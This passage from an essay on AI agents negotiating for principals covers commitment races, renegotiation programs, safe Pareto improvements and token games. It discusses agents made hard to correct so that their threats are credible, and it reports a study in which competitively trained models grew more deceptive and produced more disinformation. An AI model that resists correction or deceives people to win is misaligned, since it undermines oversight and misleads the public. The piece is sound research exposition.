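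Each AI has an incentive to lock first, which tends to shrink the time between their locks. Suppose both lock at random moments within the same ten minutes, and checking takes one minute. The chance that they lock less than a minute apart is 19%. If rushing shortens the ten minutes to two, the chance rises to 75%. This rush to commit first is called a commitment race. Faster agents don't make the race worse if checking speeds up as much as locking does, but checking may well lag, since cryptographic proofs for large models are still slow and an AI could presumably set a demand almost instantly.

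An AI can reasonably lock without looking. Suppose a clash leaves both AIs with nothing, and two AIs that hold back split the resource evenly. If p is the chance that the other AI locks, locking yields 60(1 − p) on average and holding back yields 40p + 50(1 − p), so locking is better whenever p is below 20%. Two AIs that each put that chance below 20% can therefore both lock, even though each acted sensibly on its own beliefs.

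Each AI could try to prevent conflict by promising to drop its demand if it finds that the other's is incompatible. DiGiovanni explains that this may fail because an AI that can see the other's promise can exploit it by demanding a lot, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional. The seller's instruction to hold out for 70 had the same problem, since it was worthless once the buyer knew that the seller would withdraw it in response to a low offer.

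It is uncertain whether AIs will be able to lock anything this firmly. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that systems built like today's may be too opaque to understand one another, and so may be poor at making commitments even if they outdo humans at most other things. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to understand. Leskelä also considers a jointly built, much more capable arbitrator that would verify everyone's commitments, though it might take more resources than the resulting deals are worth. An arbitrator could shorten the delay in the 60% example, but it wouldn't settle which AI should go first.

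### Writing a way out into the program

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose that agents agree in advance only on how to avoid the worst result of a clash. The paper also calls this renegotiation, but it doesn't involve a principal changing its mind. The rule is written into each program from the start, applies only if both programs have it, and doesn't lower either side's original demand.

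In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. Each principal may expect the other's assistant to give way to a truly stubborn one, so both send a stubborn assistant and nobody meets.

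A renegotiation program keeps the stubborn program as its default and adds a few steps:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If they would clash, it looks up the replacement that its own rule gives for that clash, and the one that the other program's rule gives.
4. If the two replacements match, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it sticks to its default.

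If both rules replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. Adding the rule seems to leave a principal no worse off, because the program behaves as before against any opponent that won't renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well with some such rule as without one.

The two rules still have to name the same replacement, and the players could disagree about that too. A more elaborate version has each program submit a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Under further assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes that both get at least as much as they would in the efficient outcome that is worst for them.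 In the meeting example, each player gets at least 1.

This guarantee can be quite small. If two AIs can divide 100 in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing. The guarantee therefore adds nothing if a clash merely wastes the 100, but if a clash also does 50 in damage to each side, the guarantee spares each of them that loss. It protects against ruinous conflict, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with some beliefs will get no more than the guarantee.

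The result also relies on strong assumptions about the players, who must be able to read each other's code exactly, recognize a renegotiation program, and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that they submit their programs simultaneously, which rules out a race to go first. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous moves, but says that this still needs checking.

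The most debatable assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. The argument is that the other side would gain nothing by doing so. But an agent might bargain harder against anyone who has a fallback, reasoning that such opponents have less to fear from a clash. DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the more elaborate version, which offers the fallback even to opponents who respond by demanding more, so they have little to lose by trying. Withholding the fallback from such opponents looks like an easy fix, but DiGiovanni had not yet formally confirmed that it works.

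The rule also has to work when a principal can change its mind. In the meeting example it does, because once one assistant has gone to slot 3, the other's principal can't gain by switching. DiGiovanni and colleagues also describe two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory and instead accept a lottery that gives each the same odds as the war. The party that loses the lottery gets no territory and may then prefer to fight, so the rule works only if that party can no longer change its agent's instructions.

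## Does giving an agent other preferences conflict with aligning it?

In the quantity game, an agent that wants only profit earns firm 1's owner 16, while an agent that also values each unit sold at 3 earns 18. The owner's objective is profit, so if alignment means sharing the principal's objective, the owner does better with the less aligned agent, provided that firm 2 knows what the agent is pursuing and responds to it.

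People who try to align AI agents usually hope that an agent will share the principal's objective, produce results the principal wants, and accept the principal's corrections. An agent without a rival can often do all three. In the quantity game, however, the owner gets a better result from the sales-loving agent, even though the profit-maximizing agent is the one that shares the owner's objective. That better result also depends on firm 2 believing that the owner won't change the objective back. The conflict with correction is therefore probably the harder one, because firm 2 has little reason to rely on an agent's current objective if the agent always accepts a new one.

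Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, observe that people usually describe alignment as a match between goals, although the principal ultimately cares about what the agent does. They count a system as aligned with its operator if it pursues goals consistent with the operator's. The sales-loving agent is aligned under this definition if "consistent" means that its goal serves the owner's, but not if the two goals must be the same.

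### Choosing preferences on purpose

Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but whoever builds an AI agent has to choose them. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) called for a theory of how to do this. One of its examples comes close to strategic delegation. People may refuse to buy self-driving cars that don't put their occupants first, so giving cars selfish objectives could save more lives overall, because more people would switch to a safer technology.

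Conitzer also wrote that whoever designs an agent's algorithm "has a strong form of commitment power and might as well use it". But Conitzer rejected functional decision theory, which generally has agents act as they would have committed to act beforehand, and called one of its implications unacceptable. Suppose someone who can predict your actions perfectly will pay you $100 if they expect that you would do something disastrous for everyone if you weren't paid. Under the theory, you should carry out the disaster even if you learn of the arrangement only after the predictor has decided not to pay.

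None of this is a claim that designing preferences conflicts with alignment. Much of the paper is closer to ordinary alignment. For example, it proposes combining several stakeholders' views on what an agent's objective should be.

### Two countries and a desert

Changing agents' objectives can help every principal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country's representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can send either the military or only the country's leader. In the payoff table, Aliceland's choices are in the rows, and its payoff comes first.

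| | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, military | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, military | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other country does, either option with the military beats both options without it. Both representatives therefore use the military. If both demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each country with −3.

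The countries can agree to give different instructions. Each tells its representative to leave the military at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives then play this game:

| | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, leader | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the larger table. If the representatives would have gone to war, they now both send leaders to demand the desert, and each country really gets 1. Otherwise, each country gets what it would have got anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off however the agents would have played. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric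 equilibrium, then under the original instructions war breaks out one time in 16 and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise this average to 1.

The argument makes two assumptions about how representatives play. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, whatever the options are called. I expect a careful strategist to satisfy the second assumption more reliably than a language model, which might be more willing to send a leader than an army even when the payoffs are identical.

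If the countries left the military at home but told their representatives the truth about a clash between leaders, both representatives would demand the desert, because demanding yields 1 or 2 and refraining yields 0 or 1. Each country would get 1 for certain, but a country that had expected its representative to win the desert, worth 2, would lose by agreeing. The false −3 preserves that country's chance of winning. Unlike a sales bonus, which works by changing how the rival behaves, these instructions keep the bargaining as it was and make its worst outcome harmless.

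Each country's instruction must depend on the other's. If Aliceland left its military at home whatever Bobbesia's instruction was, Bobbesia could send its own and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. A country would have the same incentive if it could secretly change its instruction after the other had checked it. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own, so the only difference in objectives is the one the countries introduced.

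Sometimes one principal can make such a change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and choose between two projects. The first robot would normally steal from the resource, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell the robot to value the projects' outcomes as if theft and restricted access still occurred. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both robots choose projects as before. If both work on the first owner's favourite project, for example, the owners' payoffs rise from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3.

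### Do altered objectives help only when cooperation fails?

The two countries gain because their representatives might otherwise fail to avoid a war. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to examine whether this is true in general. In its model, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The paper measures an agent's alignment by putting the agent's payoffs and its principal's on a common scale and comparing them, so that identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. It also measures how competently each agent pursues its own preferences, how similar the agents' preferences are, and how well the agents cooperate despite their differences.

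Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost all the welfare at stake even if every agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and responds to the others without error. If the agents also cooperate perfectly, the outcome is efficient for the principals. Changing the agents' objectives can therefore benefit all the principals only when cooperation is imperfect.

A single principal can still gain at another's expense. In the model, agents that cooperate perfectly maximize the sum of their own payoffs. Suppose one option gives the first principal 6 and the second 0, while another gives them 2 and 5. The agents choose the second option because its total is 7 rather than 6. If the first principal has its agent count every payoff double, the totals become 12 and 9, and the agents choose the first option. The first agent still ranks every outcome as its principal does, so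 it still has a perfect alignment score.

Sourbut and colleagues show that perfectly aligned, competent and cooperative agents are sure to maximize the principals' total payoff if every agent's payoffs are on the same scale relative to its principal's. But they "do not focus on principals' responses to each other's choice of agents", and those responses would tempt a principal to exaggerate, much as users gain by misreporting to their own learning agents.

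Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible average. In simplified form,

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × (agents' errors + failures to cooperate) + remainder,

where r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder can be dropped if that scale is the same for everyone or if all the agents have the same preferences. This is an upper limit, so less alignment weakens the guarantee without necessarily making the result worse. When both owners alter their agents' objectives, the firms' total profit falls from 32 to about 23 in the quantity game but rises from 32 to 64 in the price game. Sourbut and colleagues found in simulations of small random games that principals did better on average as alignment rose, but no principal in those simulations chose an agent with a rival in mind.

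### An objective that outlives its purpose

A change to an agent's objective that helps its owner in one market can hurt the owner in another. If the agent with the sales bonus of 3 moves to the price game, it charges 2, its rival charges 3, and the owner's profit falls from 16 to 10.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only to an agent that is almost perfectly aligned. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment if the agent knows more than the principal or has better options. The principal then accepts the misalignment because the agent is competent, as a client might accept a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. But the same limit on scope seems to apply to strategic delegation,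 where the principal needs the altered objective to stay within the task it was chosen for.

Training an agent to win may also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion weights each, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the trained models' messages about new products, candidates and stories for deception and other harms.

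The trained models won more often, and harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates were low to begin with. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the version with comments, and the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the one exception, Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

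This suggests that an agent trained to beat rivals may adopt methods its owner never chose. It doesn't show that those methods spread to other tasks, because El and Zou tested the models only on the tasks the models were trained for. They do cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and found harmful or deceptive behaviour in other areas. Bargaining hard on price isn't obviously unsafe, so training an agent to do it might not have the same effect.

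Both findings concern training, which changes a model's weights. An instruction in a prompt doesn't change them, so it shouldn't affect a later task that runs without it. It might still affect unrelated behaviour while it is in place. El and Zou mention research in which emotional pressure or an immersive story brought out misaligned behaviour without further training. A prompt is easy to remove, which limits the danger but also makes it a weak commitment. Training a hard line into the model is more difficult to reverse, so it may convince a rival, but it is also more likely to affect other tasks.

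### Who else bears the cost?

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which considers only the operator's goals, from social alignment, which considers everyone the system affects. A mismatch between the owner's and the agent's objectives can either help or harm outsiders, as the two games between firms show. When both owners in the quantity-setting game pay sales bonuses, their combined profit falls by about 9, but their customers gain about 14 from lower prices and larger output. When both owners in the price-setting game penalize sales, the firms gain 32, all of it from customers, who buy the same 8 units at twice the price.

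Korinek and Balwit point out that society lets companies take business from each other if consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. The sales bonuses would probably pass that test, but the sales penalties seem less likely to. Competition between countries raises the same problem on a larger scale, because an agent that serves one country well may endanger others. Korinek and Balwit suggest that people almost everywhere might agree to keep humans involved in the most important decisions that autonomous weapons make. A country that removed human control to make its threats credible would violate that norm even if the agent did exactly what the country wanted.

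They propose imposing some norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. A rule against deceiving customers, for instance, would apply whatever objective the owner assigned. El and Zou's results suggest that putting such a rule in the prompt may not be enough if training rewards breaking it.

### Can an aligned agent commit without new preferences?

A principal can often constrain an agent's actions without changing its objective. Suppose the seller who wants 70 out of 100 leaves a deposit of 70 with a third party, who keeps it if the seller's agent accepts anything less. An agent that wants exactly what the seller wants will refuse 40, because accepting would lose the seller the deposit. A buyer who knows this offers 70. The agent remains open to correction, because the seller can still order it to accept 40, but the seller then forfeits the deposit.

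The seller and the third party might agree to split the deposit after a low offer, which is the renegotiation problem again. They would have to solve it with contracts and courts, but the agent's preferences wouldn't need to change. Conitzer notes that game-theoretic systems for security work already commit in this sense, by computing the best randomized plan to commit to.

Joint commitments can replace the false payoffs in the desert example too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes token games, in which the players agree what real actions each combination of meaningless moves will lead to, and then announce their moves. In its example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. Each can make a claim by announcement or with its navy. Claiming the whole seaway would normally backfire, because the other country would claim only the disputed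 part and gain from international outrage. Each country may expect a payoff of 5 from sending its navy while the other only makes an announcement, and no single agreed outcome gives both of them 5.

Instead, each country writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They then carry out the actions in the last column.

| Choices | Usual payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries do |
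|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share the disputed part with a 20% chance; otherwise one of them, chosen at random, takes the whole seaway |
| First writes "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | First takes the whole seaway with a two-thirds chance, second with one-third |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Share the disputed part or clash at sea, with equal chances |

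Every token payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the usual payoff, so the game has the same structure. On the same two assumptions, the countries should play it the same way. Neither country does worse on average in any row, although a naval clash is still possible. Everyone can check the papers, the random draw and the countries' actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that proving a representative follows an altered objective would require knowing far more about how it makes decisions. In a token game, the countries keep their own preferences and can play in person.

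In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) added payments between the players and compared the methods on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine options per player. The table gives the share of games in which each method offers a safe Pareto improvement, and the share in which both players can strictly gain.

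| Method | Some improvement exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered objectives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered objectives with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments do far better than altered objectives with payments, but only one player can gain in 71% of the games that token games improve. The advantage nearly disappears if both players have to gain. The payoffs in these games are also independent random numbers, and the payments have no limits or costs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real negotiations could benefit.

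The players must also agree on which improvement to use. With altered objectives and no payments, they preferred the same improvement in 6.2% of all games and had something to bargain over in only 0.2%. With token games and payments, they preferred the same improvement in 4.9% and had something to bargain over in 8.4%. So token games, though easier to verify, may be harder to agree on. They are also of little use to firm 1's owner, who gains from the sales bonus at firm 2's expense, so firm 2 would have no reason to sign.
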